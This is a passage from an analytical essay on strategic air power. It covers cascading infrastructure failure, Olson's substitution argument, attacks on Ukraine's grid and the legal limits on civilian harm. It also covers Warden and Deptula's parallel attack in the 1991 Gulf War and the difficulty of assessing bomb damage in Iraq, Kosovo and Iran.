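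This result assumes that every node fails as soon as its partner does, but real stations have fuel stocks, backup generators and staff who can operate equipment by hand. In *Interdependent Networks* (2010), Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline when enough nodes can keep working without a partner.

Power grids cause a further difficulty, because electricity does not follow the shortest path on a map. Suppose two lines supply a town, each carrying 60 units with a limit of 100. If one fails, all 120 units shift to the other, which overloads and switches itself off, so the town loses all its power. If operators quickly disconnect 20 units of demand, the second line stays on and the town keeps 100. A network diagram would show only that the town still had a connection after the first failure, not the overload or how to prevent it.

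Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested how much this matters in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated failures in models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network, and compared damage measures based only on the network's connections to blackout sizes from a power-flow model. Deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures on every measure. But the most damaging type of attack depended on the measure used, and the measures were only mildly correlated across individual simulations. A planner who had only the wiring diagram could therefore be confident that the choice of targets mattered but still pick the wrong ones.

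### Doing without

Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued that blockades and bombing so often disappointed the people who ordered them because of *substitution*. A country that loses something uses less of it, replaces it with something else, or moves what remains from unimportant uses to important ones. The best-known case is the American bombing of the ball-bearing factories around Schweinfurt in 1943. Allied analysts considered ball bearings essential to German arms production, and these factories provided about half of Germany's capacity to make them. The bombers destroyed much of that capacity, yet arms production was almost unaffected. According to Harrison's account of Olson's work, German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would do, and they moved labor and capital into rebuilding the lost capacity at scattered sites.

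Olson concluded that no small industry is essential to a whole economy, because a country can always find the resources to replace something small. This contradicts the story of the propeller spring that had impressed the instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School. But that shortage happened in peacetime, when nobody had much reason to find a way around it.

Food seems a harder case, but Olson thought people were wrong to call any good essential in itself. What matters is the use. A rich country feeds grain to cattle and brews it into beer, and it can stop doing both long before anyone starves. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, describe how this worked. Britain produced only 35 percent of its food before the war, and in April 1917 German submarines sank more than 850,000 tons of shipping. The government responded by:

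- grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys, 99 percent of whose ships arrived safely
- buying more from North America, so that each ship could make more trips
- postponing construction, which freed space that imported timber and steel would have taken up
- milling more flour from each ton of grain and restricting brewing
- paying farmers to plow up pasture, because an acre of grain or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grazing

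Average food consumption hardly fell. Germans went hungry even though their country had produced 80 percent of its own food before the war. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German consumption to the blockade, and most of the rest to a collapse in farm output after the government took too many resources for the war. Anyone judging the blockade by the hunger alone would have overestimated its effect.

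Losing part of a supply can matter little at first. For example, a hypothetical country with 100 units of electricity loses 40 to an attack. Its government cuts the least important uses first, but imperfectly, because a few arms factories share power lines with districts it has to switch off.

| Use | Before | After losing 40 units | After losing 30 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, water and food supply | 25 | 25 | 15 |
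| Army and arms factories | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Other industry | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Comforts and display | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **30** |

Essential uses, the top two rows, fall from 55 units to 52 after the first attack, a loss of about 5 percent, although the country has lost 40 percent of its power. When the second attack removes another 30 units, the government has only 8 units of other industry left to cut, so essential uses drop to 30, a total loss of 45 percent. An attacker who stopped after the first attack would think the bombing had failed, and one who extrapolated from it would badly underestimate the harm the second would do.

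Olson recognized that substitution works best in a rich country that has plenty of unimportant uses to cut, and when the attacker destroys only part of the supply. Germany's fuel supply met neither condition by late 1944. Germany had built synthetic oil plants because it had little crude oil of its own, so the plants were already a substitute. After it lost access to Romanian oil in August 1944 and bombing wrecked the plants, its plans for the Ardennes offensive that December relied on capturing Allied fuel.

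Rinaldi tried to fit Olson's findings into his own theory by suggesting that an economy returns to its usual pattern after a small shock but can shift to a very different pattern after a large shock. This describes the German case well enough, but he offered no way to find the dividing line before an attack, which a planner would need to do to exploit a cascade. The line also moves because the defender keeps repairing damage and building up stocks.

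### Ukraine's electricity and public opinion

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power system in October 2022. By September 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter*, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage and occupation. An assessment that the World Bank published with the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the United Nations in February 2025 found 70 percent more damaged or destroyed energy assets than a year earlier. In January 2026, strikes during severe cold left thousands of apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating, and President Volodymyr Zelensky declared a state of emergency in the energy sector.

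The system had nonetheless kept working through more than three years of attacks, for reasons that fit Olson's argument. Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, just after the full-scale invasion, and could import electricity. Crews repaired equipment repeatedly, often with parts from abroad. Operators switched districts off in turn, which protected hospitals and stopped the remaining lines from overloading. Businesses and households bought generators and batteries. Demand had also fallen, because industry had shrunk and millions of people had left. The blackouts still did harm, but they did not stop Ukraine's army from fighting or make its government accept Russia's terms.

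Gallup reported in August 2025 that 69 percent of Ukrainians wanted a negotiated end to the war as soon as possible and 24 percent wanted to fight until victory, almost exactly the reverse of 2022. Over the following winter, however, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that more than 60 percent said they were willing to endure the war for as long as necessary. People can hold both views, since wanting negotiations is different from accepting any terms Russia offers.

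The surveys cannot show how much of the change the blackouts caused, because over the same years Ukrainians lived through heavy military losses, a failed counteroffensive in 2023 and doubts about American aid. The surveys also left out people in occupied areas and most of those who had fled abroad.

Warden's defenders can reasonably reply that Russia spread its attacks over years, which gave Ukraine time to make repairs, whereas Warden wanted everything struck within days. They can add that Ukraine had wealthy allies that supplied equipment and electricity, and that a country without them might have fared much worse. But the war in Ukraine fits the exception Warden made for wars with very high stakes, and his theory would need evidence that an attacker can get results in such wars too.

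### Civilian harm and the law

Warden condemned attacks on civilians and put the population in a different ring from electricity and fuel, but the diagram makes the two rings look more separate than they are. People need electricity to pump water, treat sewage, heat homes and run hospitals. When the power fails for long enough, some people die of cold, disease or untreated illness, even if no bomb lands near them.

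The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. An attacker may aim only at a military objective, meaning an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A power station that supplies both an air base and a city is a *dual-use* facility, and its military use can make it a lawful target. The rule of *proportionality* then forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders must judge this before the attack, using what they know then, and must take feasible precautions to reduce the harm. The treaty also specially protects things civilians need to survive, such as food and drinking water supplies. The United States has not ratified the treaty but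 accepts its proportionality rule as binding.

Some of Warden's reasons for striking organic essentials fit these rules badly. He valued the political and economic trouble that a blackout would cause an enemy government. On the usual reading of the treaty, such pressure is not a military advantage, so it cannot justify civilian harm. The United States reads the rules more broadly than many other states and also counts some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives.

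Substitution makes the problem worse. In the invented example, the first attack removes 40 units of electricity, but the government protects its military, so the army and its factories lose only 3 units and civilians lose the other 37. After the second attack, hospitals and water pumps are short of power as well. A planner who assumed that everyone would lose the same share would overestimate the military advantage and underestimate the harm to civilians, which the law requires an attacker to compare.

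Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm attackers must count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that they must count the indirect harm they can foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power, while some military lawyers would count less. The more a planner relies on knowing how damage spreads, the harder it is to claim that this harm was unforeseeable, because a staff that can trace the effects of a power failure to an arms factory can usually trace them to the hospital as well.

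In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defense minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system between October 2022 and March 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects. They added that even if some installations might have been military objectives, the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive. The warrants are not convictions, and Russia rejects the court's authority.

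## Parallel attack: striking the whole system at once

Warden wanted to deny an enemy the time for repairs that Ukraine had. In *parallel attack*, the attacker strikes many vital parts of the enemy at nearly the same time. A *serial attack* hits only one or two targets a day, so the defender can deal with them in turn. Warden believed the weapons of 1991 had made parallel attack possible on a large scale for the first time, and that older thinking about war was now obsolete.

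David Deptula, the war's principal target planner, gives the fullest account of parallel attack in *Effects-Based Operations* (2001). He credits the term to Warden's old directorate on the Air Staff, which began using it just after the war.

### The circuit and the three cases

The name comes from electrical circuits. In a series circuit, current passes through each bulb to reach the next, while in a parallel circuit each bulb has its own path to the battery. Deptula compared older bombing campaigns to current passing through the bulbs one by one, and the 1991 campaign to current reaching them all at once.

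The circuit analogy is loose as physics, because bulbs in both kinds of circuit light up almost instantly. The difference people notice is that one dead bulb puts out a whole string wired in series, while the other bulbs in a parallel circuit stay lit. An attacker would therefore prefer an enemy wired in series, since a single hit would stop everything. The Air Corps Tactical School's instructors expected roughly this of an industrial economy. Striking everywhere at once makes most sense against an enemy whose parts can keep working without each other. Parallel attack thus relies less than the rest of Warden's theory on damage spreading from ring to ring, and it needs many more weapons.

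Deptula drew three cases, each with five kinds of target:

| Case | What the attacker strikes | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Serial attack | Early warning radars, air defense operations centers, airfields, missile sites, leadership | One after another |
| Simultaneous attack weighted against air defenses | The same five | All together |
| Simultaneous attack on all vital systems | Leadership, essential industries, transport, links between leaders and population, armed forces | All together |

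In serial attack, each strike clears the way for the next, and the attacker reaches the leadership last. Attackers had good reason to strike the defenses first. On 14 October 1943, the US Eighth Air Force attacked Schweinfurt while the German fighter defenses were still working, and it lost 20 percent of its force.

Hitting the air defenses all at once saves time, but four of the five strikes still go to targets that matter only because they are in the way. It also takes large formations of aircraft, so an attacker can do it in only a few places or only once. The last case becomes possible when aircraft can slip past the defenses without destroying them and directly attack five systems. These closely resemble Warden's rings, except that Deptula listed the links between leaders and population where Warden listed the population itself.

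Deptula described parallel attack in three dimensions, not just time. In *time*, the attacker strikes many targets within hours. In *space*, the strikes cover the whole country, so distance doesn't protect any target. Across *levels of war*, the attacker strikes national leaders (strategic), the headquarters that run armies and air defenses (operational) and fighting units (tactical) at the same time.

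### What a defender does with time

Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets at the strategic level, with perhaps ten aimpoints each. An aimpoint is the exact spot a bomb should hit, such as one transformer in a power station. He described the targets as small, very expensive and hard to repair, with few backups. Warden thought that if an attacker struck a large enough share of them at the same time, the damage would be impossible to overcome.

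In his account, a defender under serial attack can spread activity out over time, strengthen the defenses of the targets likely to come next, concentrate repair crews on the few places already hit, and strike back. Deptula found the same problem in the bombing of Germany. The campaign against ball-bearing and aircraft factories took seven months, the one against transport took five, and the one against oil took six. While the bombers concentrated on one industry, the others could recover.

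A toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose a country has 300 vital elements, and a damaged element takes ten days to repair on average. A serial attacker hits two working elements a day. At first the number out of action rises, but more damage also means more repairs. If *D* elements are down, crews finish about *D*/10 of them a day, so the number stops rising when:

*D*/10 = 2, or *D* = 20

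The attacker could continue for a year and still keep only about 20 elements down, less than 7 percent of the country.

A parallel attacker hits 150 elements on the first day and puts half the country out of action. If each damaged element has the same chance of returning to service every day, the number still down after *t* days without further attack is:

150 × e^(−*t*/10)

This gives 55 elements after ten days and about seven after thirty. The country suffers a severe shock and then mostly recovers within a month.

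The two attackers do equally well if measured by total days of lost service. Each hit removes an element for ten days on average, so 150 hits cause 1,500 days of lost service whether they land on one day or over 75. If harm rises in proportion to the number of elements down, striking them together has no benefit. Parallel attack is worth the effort only if the country stops functioning once enough elements are down at the same time.

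Suppose the country stops functioning when more than 100 elements are down. The serial attacker never gets close to that threshold. The parallel attacker crosses it at once, but after four days repairs bring the number of elements down back below it. Keeping 100 elements down after that takes ten new hits a day, five times the serial attacker's effort. Any attacker that can act in many places at once, whether an air force or a group of AI agents, would have to keep acting after the first strike.

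Steven Schneider's *Parallel Warfare* (1998), a thesis for the Army's staff college, uses a starfish to make a similar point. A starfish's arms grow back, so an attacker who can't destroy its center has to keep cutting them off.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the factors the model omits would strengthen Warden's case. The model assumes that there are always enough repair crews, so they fix 15 elements a day when 150 are down and two a day when 20 are down. Real crews, spare parts and cranes are limited. If crews can fix no more than three elements a day, the serial attacker still keeps only 20 down, but the parallel attacker has 120 down after ten days instead of 55, and the country stays over the threshold for nearly 17 days instead of four. The model also gives the defender no way to protect what is left. If new defenses stop half of the serial attacker's strikes, the number down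 falls from 20 to ten.

The model also omits other factors that favor the defender. It treats all 300 elements as equally important and assumes that the attacker knows where they are and never misses. It also leaves out substitution. Its threshold is sharp and known in advance, whereas a real country may decline gradually.

### Stealth and precision

Deptula gave three reasons why nobody had fought this way before the Gulf War. Bombs were so inaccurate that commanders had to send many aircraft against a single target. Air defenses had become so dangerous that most aircraft in a raid were there to protect the few carrying bombs. And planners had thought about destroying targets rather than controlling the systems those targets belonged to. Guided bombs dealt with the inaccuracy, and stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, dealt with the defenses. He thought these two technologies,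 neither mature before the mid-1980s, made the new way of planning possible.

According to a chart that Warden's directorate made in 1990, bombers with the accuracy of the B-17 in World War II would need 9,070 bombs for a 90 percent chance of hitting a small bunker once, while an aircraft with laser-guided bombs would need one.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, spent years checking the Pentagon's and manufacturers' claims about the air campaign. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) includes a sample of 20 targets, each with a single aimpoint, that aircraft attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs. Every target received at least two bombs, and the average was four. The Defense Department replied that most of the targets were hardened bunkers, shelters or bridges, which usually take more than one direct hit. Four bombs instead of thousands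 is still a huge improvement, but a planner who budgets one bomb for each aimpoint will run out long before the end of the target list.

Stealth reduced the number of escorts a raid needed. In 1972 a typical American raid on North Vietnam used 62 combat aircraft to get 16 fighter-bombers to the target and back. In one of the first raids of the Gulf War, near Basra, 38 non-stealth aircraft and three drones flew so that eight of the aircraft could bomb three aimpoints. At the same time, 20 F-117 stealth aircraft were assigned 37 aimpoints elsewhere, in areas that Deptula considered at least as dangerous.

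His best-known figures cover the whole war. The F-117s flew 1,299 of 74,091 combat sorties, or 1.75 percent, and attacked 298 of the 688 targets on the master list, or 43 percent. They did attack a disproportionate share of the targets, but these figures exaggerate the contrast. The sortie total includes every flight by a coalition fighter or bomber, even those that had nothing to do with the list. The F-117s also shared many of their targets with other aircraft. GAO found 49 that the older, non-stealthy F-111F had also bombed. The F-111F had a higher reported rate of hits per strike on those targets, though it could carry twice as many bombs. The 43 percent also includes every target the F-117s attacked, whether or not it was put out of action.

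### The first night

The campaign against Iraq began before dawn on 17 January 1991. Deptula had devised its main planning document, the master attack plan, which set out the targets, timing and aircraft for each attack. It listed more than 50 targets for the first 90 minutes and 152 for the first 24 hours, not counting Iraqi army units and missile sites. By his count, the Eighth Air Force had attacked 124 different targets between its first heavy bomber raid in August 1942 and the end of 1943.

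These figures are for planned targets. *Firing for Effects*, a shorter version of the same argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes them as targets that coalition aircraft had "struck". It also credits the F-117s with attacks on 76 separate targets in the first 24 hours. In his longer paper, Deptula explained that he had counted lines in the plan, so a target on two lines would count twice. GAO, using the F-117 wing's records, listed only 37 targets for the F-117s in that period, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same flights.

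GAO found that the F-117s had hit 57 percent of those 37 targets. The wing had planned to drop 60 bombs. It recorded 31 hits and 16 misses, and did not drop the other 13. About half of the recorded hits lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records, so the true figure may have been lower.

The shortfall matters more in parallel attack than in serial attack. A serial attacker who misses loses little and can try again the next day. In the toy model, if only 57 percent of the parallel attacker's 150 strikes succeed, about 86 elements go down, fewer than the 100 needed to stop the country from functioning. The attacker can send more aircraft to allow for misses, but then has fewer for other targets.

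Deptula helped plan the campaign he described, so his figures need an outside check. He compared them with those of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large study that the Air Force commissioned in August 1991, and took his sortie totals from it. Eliot Cohen, the political scientist whose criticism Fadok had cited, directed the Survey with a staff of civilian and military analysts. The Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) supports Deptula's view that the coalition used air power very differently than in earlier wars. But its researchers had no Iraqi records, and they thought much about the campaign's impact on the regime and its armed forces remained unclear.

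The Survey isn't a fully independent check on Deptula either, since its main author on operations thanked him for being so generous with his time. The Survey also repeated the claim that 80 percent of the F-117s' bombs had hit their targets, a rate GAO later put somewhere between 55 and 80 percent. GAO estimated that a scheduled F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of damaging its target, after allowing for the quarter of strikes in which the aircraft dropped no bomb, usually because of weather. The evidence for what the coalition planned and flew is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how it affected Iraq.

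### Eight aircraft or two

The plan could cover so many targets partly because the planners stopped trying to destroy all of them. In August 1990 American intelligence knew of two sector operations centers, the underground headquarters that directed Iraq's air defenses. Weapons experts calculated that destroying the bunkers at each one would take eight F-117s. Only 16 F-117s were available for planning at the time, so these two targets would have used all of them.

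By the end of August, analysts had found almost ten times as many targets in the air defense system. There were four sector centers, each with three to five smaller interceptor centers under it, along with radar posts. Sending eight F-117s against each sector center would have taken 32 aircraft for those four targets alone.

One of the planners then asked what would happen if a 2,000-pound bomb went off at the other end of the building where they were working. He argued that they might survive, but they would leave. The Iraqi operators would presumably do the same, and the coalition only needed them to stop directing the defenses while ordinary aircraft flew past. By 6 September, the plan assigned no more than two F-117 loads to any sector center, so eight aircraft could attack all four. The planners had once needed sixteen for two centers.

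The reasoning is sensible, and it shows how effects-based planning makes parallel attack feasible, but people who have fled a building can come back. In the toy model, suppose lighter strikes cut the average repair time from ten days to five. After 150 hits on the first day, only 20 elements are still down on the tenth day instead of 55. Lighter strikes let the attacker cover more of the country, but the attacker has to repeat them sooner. They suited the air defense centers, which the planners needed out of action for a short period, but would suit a campaign to paralyze a whole country less well.

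The results were mixed. GAO found that the F-117s had hit nine of the 15 air defense targets assigned to them on the first night. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed 11 of the 15 and recommended further strikes on eight that were still functioning. On the third day American intelligence reported that the air defense network was "crippled but information is still being passed", and on the fifth day that it was "down but not out".

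GAO still concluded that the coalition had neutralized the network in the early days of the war. It objected to giving the F-117s all the credit, since 167 other aircraft had attacked air defense targets on the first night. This is better evidence for simultaneous attack than for stealth, because the network declined under many kinds of attack at once, even though a good number of the strikes failed.

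### Has parallel attack ended ebb and flow?

Warden argued that commanders had always had to concentrate their forces at one point, win there, and then regroup for the next attack. The enemy used the pauses to respond, so war moved back and forth. A campaign could reach what Clausewitz called a *culminating point*, which Warden described as a near balance in which the right effort by either side could have a large effect. Parallel attack would remove the pauses and, with them, the enemy's chance to turn the war around. Warden thought it achieved what Clausewitz had regarded as an unattainable ideal, striking everywhere at the same time.

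Clausewitz argued in *On War* that war never consists of a single short blow, because a state cannot bring all its resources into play at once. By resources he meant its territory, population and allies as well as its army. Much of a country's ability to resist may not exist yet on the first day of a war, so a parallel attack that day cannot destroy it.

Parallel attack also requires the attacker to know the targets beforehand. The sudden growth in the number of air defense targets in August 1990 shows how incomplete an early list can be, though the planners then had five months to improve it. They did worse with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. GAO examined 21 sites that the planners had listed in this category, but the CIA later counted 34 sites suspected of links to Iraq's chemical program alone, and UN inspectors looking for chemical weapons visited more than 60 locations. Pilots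 could also have trouble finding targets whose locations were known, and GAO concluded that the limits of aircraft sensors had made the campaign less effective. Deptula accepted that no intelligence service would ever fully understand an enemy's systems.

The number of weapons needed is another difficulty. If "a few hundred" vital targets means 300, Warden's estimate implies 3,000 aimpoints. At four bombs each, the average in GAO's sample, they would take 12,000 guided bombs, while the coalition dropped a little over 9,000 laser-guided bombs in the whole war. Four is probably too many for softer targets such as transformers. But even at one bomb each with no misses, 3,000 aimpoints would take 1,500 flights by F-117s carrying two bombs each, more than the F-117s flew in the six-week war. Cruise missiles and other aircraft could hit some of the aimpoints, but together they still could not hit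 all of them in one night.

Deptula acknowledged that there would usually be more aimpoints than weapons. He advised hitting the most important aimpoints in each system first and returning for the rest. That is good advice, but it means attacking in sequence again, which gives the enemy time to respond between rounds of strikes.

Weather lengthened those intervals in 1991. The Gulf War Air Power Survey describes the period from mid-January to the end of February as one of the longest spells of bad weather in the region's recent history. The F-117s had to abandon 18 percent of their planned strikes because of it. By 8 February, 23 days into the campaign, Horner's staff counted only 11 days of effective flying.

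Iraq made some use of the time. It kept moving its Scud missile launchers, which Deptula lists among the reasons the campaign took longer than expected. Some power plant managers shut down their plants so that the coalition would not bomb them. Deptula saw this as a success because the power went off without bombing, but an undamaged plant is also easy to restart. The Iraqi command could evidently still order an offensive almost two weeks after the first strikes. On 29 January, Iraqi troops crossed into Saudi Arabia and occupied the town of Khafji, but Iraq could not sustain the attack. Coalition aircraft battered the forces behind them, and Saudi and Qatari troops retook the town within days.

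The campaign lasted 43 days, including the ground offensive, whereas Warden had estimated six to nine days for Instant Thunder. The comparison is not quite fair, because the final plan also called for destroying the Iraqi army. Iraq never regained the initiative. The Gulf War therefore supports a narrower claim than Warden's, that a much stronger attacker who strikes widely and keeps striking can prevent most of the enemy's countermoves.

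This may hold less well against a stronger opponent. Schneider, an Air Force major, considered a possible war in Korea and a smaller one in the Balkans. He judged parallel attack a workable strategy but thought the enemy's size and sophistication would limit it. The desert had offered Iraqi forces few places to hide, and the American military had shrunk since 1991. He also warned that the literature was partisan. Air Force publications tended to favor parallel attack because it helped justify the service's budget, and the other services tended to dismiss it for the same reason.

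A larger country has more elements to hit and more crews to repair them, so the attacker is more likely to need a second and third round of strikes. To plan those rounds, the attacker needs to know which elements are still out of action. In February 1991, for example, the coalition's planners and intelligence analysts could not agree on whether they had achieved their aim against Iraq's electricity system.

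## Measuring whether an enemy has been paralyzed

Planners judge the results of a strike through *battle damage assessment* (BDA). An older Air Force targeting guide, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines BDA as a timely and accurate estimate of the damage that force has done to a chosen objective. The guide assigns this work mainly to intelligence officers and divides it into three levels. For a power station, *physical damage* is what the bombs broke. *Functional damage* is how much of its ability to generate electricity the station has lost. *Target system assessment* covers how the loss of the station has affected the whole grid.

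The levels can give different results. A station with one broken transformer may look untouched in a photograph but deliver no power. Another may be in ruins without affecting the grid, because other stations had spare capacity.

Strategic paralysis belongs to the third level and is harder to assess than a power grid because it concerns all of an enemy's systems at once. A camera can record a hole in a roof, and lights at night show whether a city has power. But paralysis is an inability to act, and an attacker can observe only that the enemy hasn't acted. The enemy may be unable to respond, may be waiting for a better moment, or may have decided that responding isn't worth the losses.

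### The electricity report of February 1991

On 15 February 1991, four weeks into the bombing of Iraq, intelligence analysts reported to the planners in Riyadh that the campaign had not met its objective against electricity, because aircraft had not destroyed every site on the list or damaged it to a set percentage. According to Deptula, the electric system in Baghdad was not operating by then, and the grid elsewhere was not much better off. His planners knew this and had already cut their attacks on power sites to the few needed to keep the system down.

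The analysts were assessing physical damage, while the planners were assessing the grid. The two measures differed most at plants whose managers had shut them down to avoid an attack. The analysts counted such a plant as a complete failure for the bombing campaign because no bomb had hit it, even though it was producing no electricity.

Later figures support Deptula on this point. Using the Defense Intelligence Agency's final wartime reports, GAO counted strikes on a target as fully successful if the agency thought no more were needed. Only 57 percent of the electricity targets that the agency assessed met this standard. Yet Iraq's generating capacity fell from about 9,500 megawatts before the war to about 2,500 by 20 January, and eventually to about 1,000.

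For nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the same scoring erred in the other direction and overstated success. Of the assessed targets, 76 percent were full successes, the best result in any category. But the nuclear program survived virtually intact, because the coalition had known about less than 15 percent of its facilities. The agency had also assessed only the 357 strategic targets that commanders had asked about, out of 862 in the main database. Scores for individual targets, even accurate ones, were therefore a poor measure of the condition of the system those targets belonged to.

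Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* criticized an earlier summary of GAO's work for suggesting that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had performed no better than older weapons. That dispute is about how well different weapons performed, and it doesn't affect the comparison between damaged sites and lost electricity.

Deptula was right to look past the individual sites to the grid, but disabling the grid was not the final goal either. According to a thesis from Air University Press (1994), the main purpose of bombing Iraq's power system was to induce strategic paralysis in the leadership in Baghdad. A blackout shows that the grid has failed, but the government may still be able to direct a war.

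The evidence on that question was much thinner. GAO found no agreed standard for how many communication links the coalition had to destroy, or how far authority had to break down, before Iraq's command counted as disrupted. Strikes fully succeeded against just over half of the assessed leadership and communications targets, and Saddam Hussein could still communicate with and direct his forces. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which GAO quotes, concluded that the evidence did not allow even a rough estimate of how much the bombing had disrupted Baghdad's national communications. Planners had also hoped that the blackout would turn Iraqis against the regime, but the Survey found no sign that it had.

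The thesis, in the version on Air University's website, drew a harsher conclusion from the longer history of such attacks: they had not achieved their stated aims in winning wars, and the only sound reason to attack electricity was to reduce arms production in a long war against a country without outside help. If that is right, the planners and analysts in 1991 were arguing over whether the coalition had met an objective that would not have paralyzed Iraq anyway.

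Poor assessment also harmed civilians. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses* reports that the Defense Department, in its final report on the war, admitted that aircraft had destroyed far more generating capacity than planned. Planners had wanted to hit switching stations, which Iraq could have repaired within days or weeks. Pilots with faulty instructions bombed the generators instead, and poor damage assessment made the problem worse. The grid remained badly damaged for many months. Human rights groups estimated that 70,000 Iraqi civilians died from hunger and poor medical care in the six months after the war, though that figure reflects damage to all of the country's infrastructure.

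### Counting tanks in Iraq and Kosovo

Damage to tanks should be much easier to assess than damage to a government, since tanks are large and stand in the open or in shallow pits. The count of destroyed tanks mattered in 1991 because the coalition's rough goal was to destroy half of the Iraqi army's equipment from the air before its own troops attacked.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* reports that in 1993 the House Armed Services Committee checked the wartime count of tanks destroyed in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Schwarzkopf's staff had estimated that aircraft destroyed 388 tanks. Photographs from U-2 reconnaissance aircraft later showed that this estimate was too high by at least 100 percent and perhaps by 134 percent, so the true figure was between about 166 and 194.

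Much of the error came from deciding how many of the pilots' claims to accept. The A-10, a slow attack aircraft, had no gun camera to confirm its pilots' claims. Army intelligence officers began by accepting 75 percent of them. CIA officials who had seen satellite photographs objected, and by the end of the war the Army counted only a third. The same 300 claims would have added 225 vehicles to the total under the first rule and 100 under the last.

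Better weapons did not make destroyed tanks easier to count, because a guided bomb or missile may leave only a small entry hole that is hard to see from above. The committee called the tank count the "greatest failure" of American intelligence in the war, according to the Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993). The Army was responsible for the count because its soldiers would face the surviving tanks, but it had no doctrine for how to do it.

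Army specialists later examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind. GAO reports that the Iraqis had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, only 28 of which the specialists attributed to aircraft. The specialists examined whatever tanks they could find, so these proportions may not hold for the whole army. Physical damage is a poor guide to paralysis because a working tank without a crew is no use to its army, but an analyst looking at a photograph would still have counted it as a threat.

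The coalition also overestimated how many Iraqi soldiers it faced. The Pentagon had estimated that there were more than 500,000 in the area. *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported a congressional study's finding that the number might have been as low as 183,000 when the ground war began. Many divisions had arrived well under strength and then lost men to desertion and bombing. Commanders believed that the Iraqi army had fewer tanks and far more soldiers than it really had.

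NATO had similar trouble in Kosovo in 1999. When the bombing ended, the Pentagon said aircraft had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. NATO sent investigators to the bomb sites and in September lowered the figure to 93. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported that an Air Force team had found only 14 wrecked tanks, and evidence on the ground for 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had listed as confirmed.

The figures of 93 and 14 measured different things. NATO counted a strike if a second source, such as cockpit video or satellite imagery, supported the pilot's report. *Newsweek*'s figure covered wrecks that investigators had found. The higher figure probably includes some decoys, since the Serbs built dummy guns from logs and old truck wheels, and the lower one leaves out any wrecks they towed away before the investigators arrived. The true number is probably between the two, but nobody has established it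 more closely. Neither count explains why Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave in while his army could still fight.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Better cameras have made it little easier to measure the effects of an attack, as the dispute over Iran's nuclear sites shows. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft and a submarine attacked uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Donald Trump said the attack had obliterated the sites. Within days, journalists obtained a preliminary DIA assessment, made with low confidence, that the attack had delayed Iran's program by only a few months. The CIA's director replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching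 some uranium again within months.

These statements conflict less than they appear to, because the CIA's director was describing facilities and Grossi was describing what the country could do. A plant can take years to rebuild, but its owner can start a smaller one elsewhere in months. Satellites could photograph the holes in the ridge above Fordow, but nobody outside Iran could see the centrifuges underneath.

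Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025), an opinion piece, attacked the leaked assessment and compared it with the 1991 argument over tanks, which its author considered a similar intelligence failure. The comparison gives his argument little support, because later evidence on tanks mostly favored the Washington officials who had doubted the claims. The bombing of Iraq's fixed sites is a closer match for Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times, American intelligence underestimated the damage to many of those sites, and aircraft sometimes bombed them again unnecessarily.

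Later information settled part of the dispute, and experts broadly agreed that the attack had badly damaged the enrichment plants. But the attack also removed the best means of measuring the damage. Before the war Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and because of the strikes, inspectors no longer knew where it was. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the stockpile, and its inspectors had not returned to the three bombed sites.

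### What captured Iraqi records showed

Attackers rarely get to read the enemy's own account of a war, but the US military did after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Joint Forces Command had a team led by the historian Kevin Woods study captured Iraqi documents and interview dozens of senior Iraqi officers and officials. The team's Iraqi Perspectives Project published its main report in 2006.

On 2 April 2003, when American troops were already close to Baghdad from the south, Iraq's defense minister passed on a message from Saddam to senior commanders. Saddam had decided that the southern advance was a deception and that the real attack would come from the west, out of Jordan. Raad al-Hamdani, the Republican Guard general fighting the Americans in the south, objected. His superiors overruled him and ordered forces to move to meet the imaginary attack.

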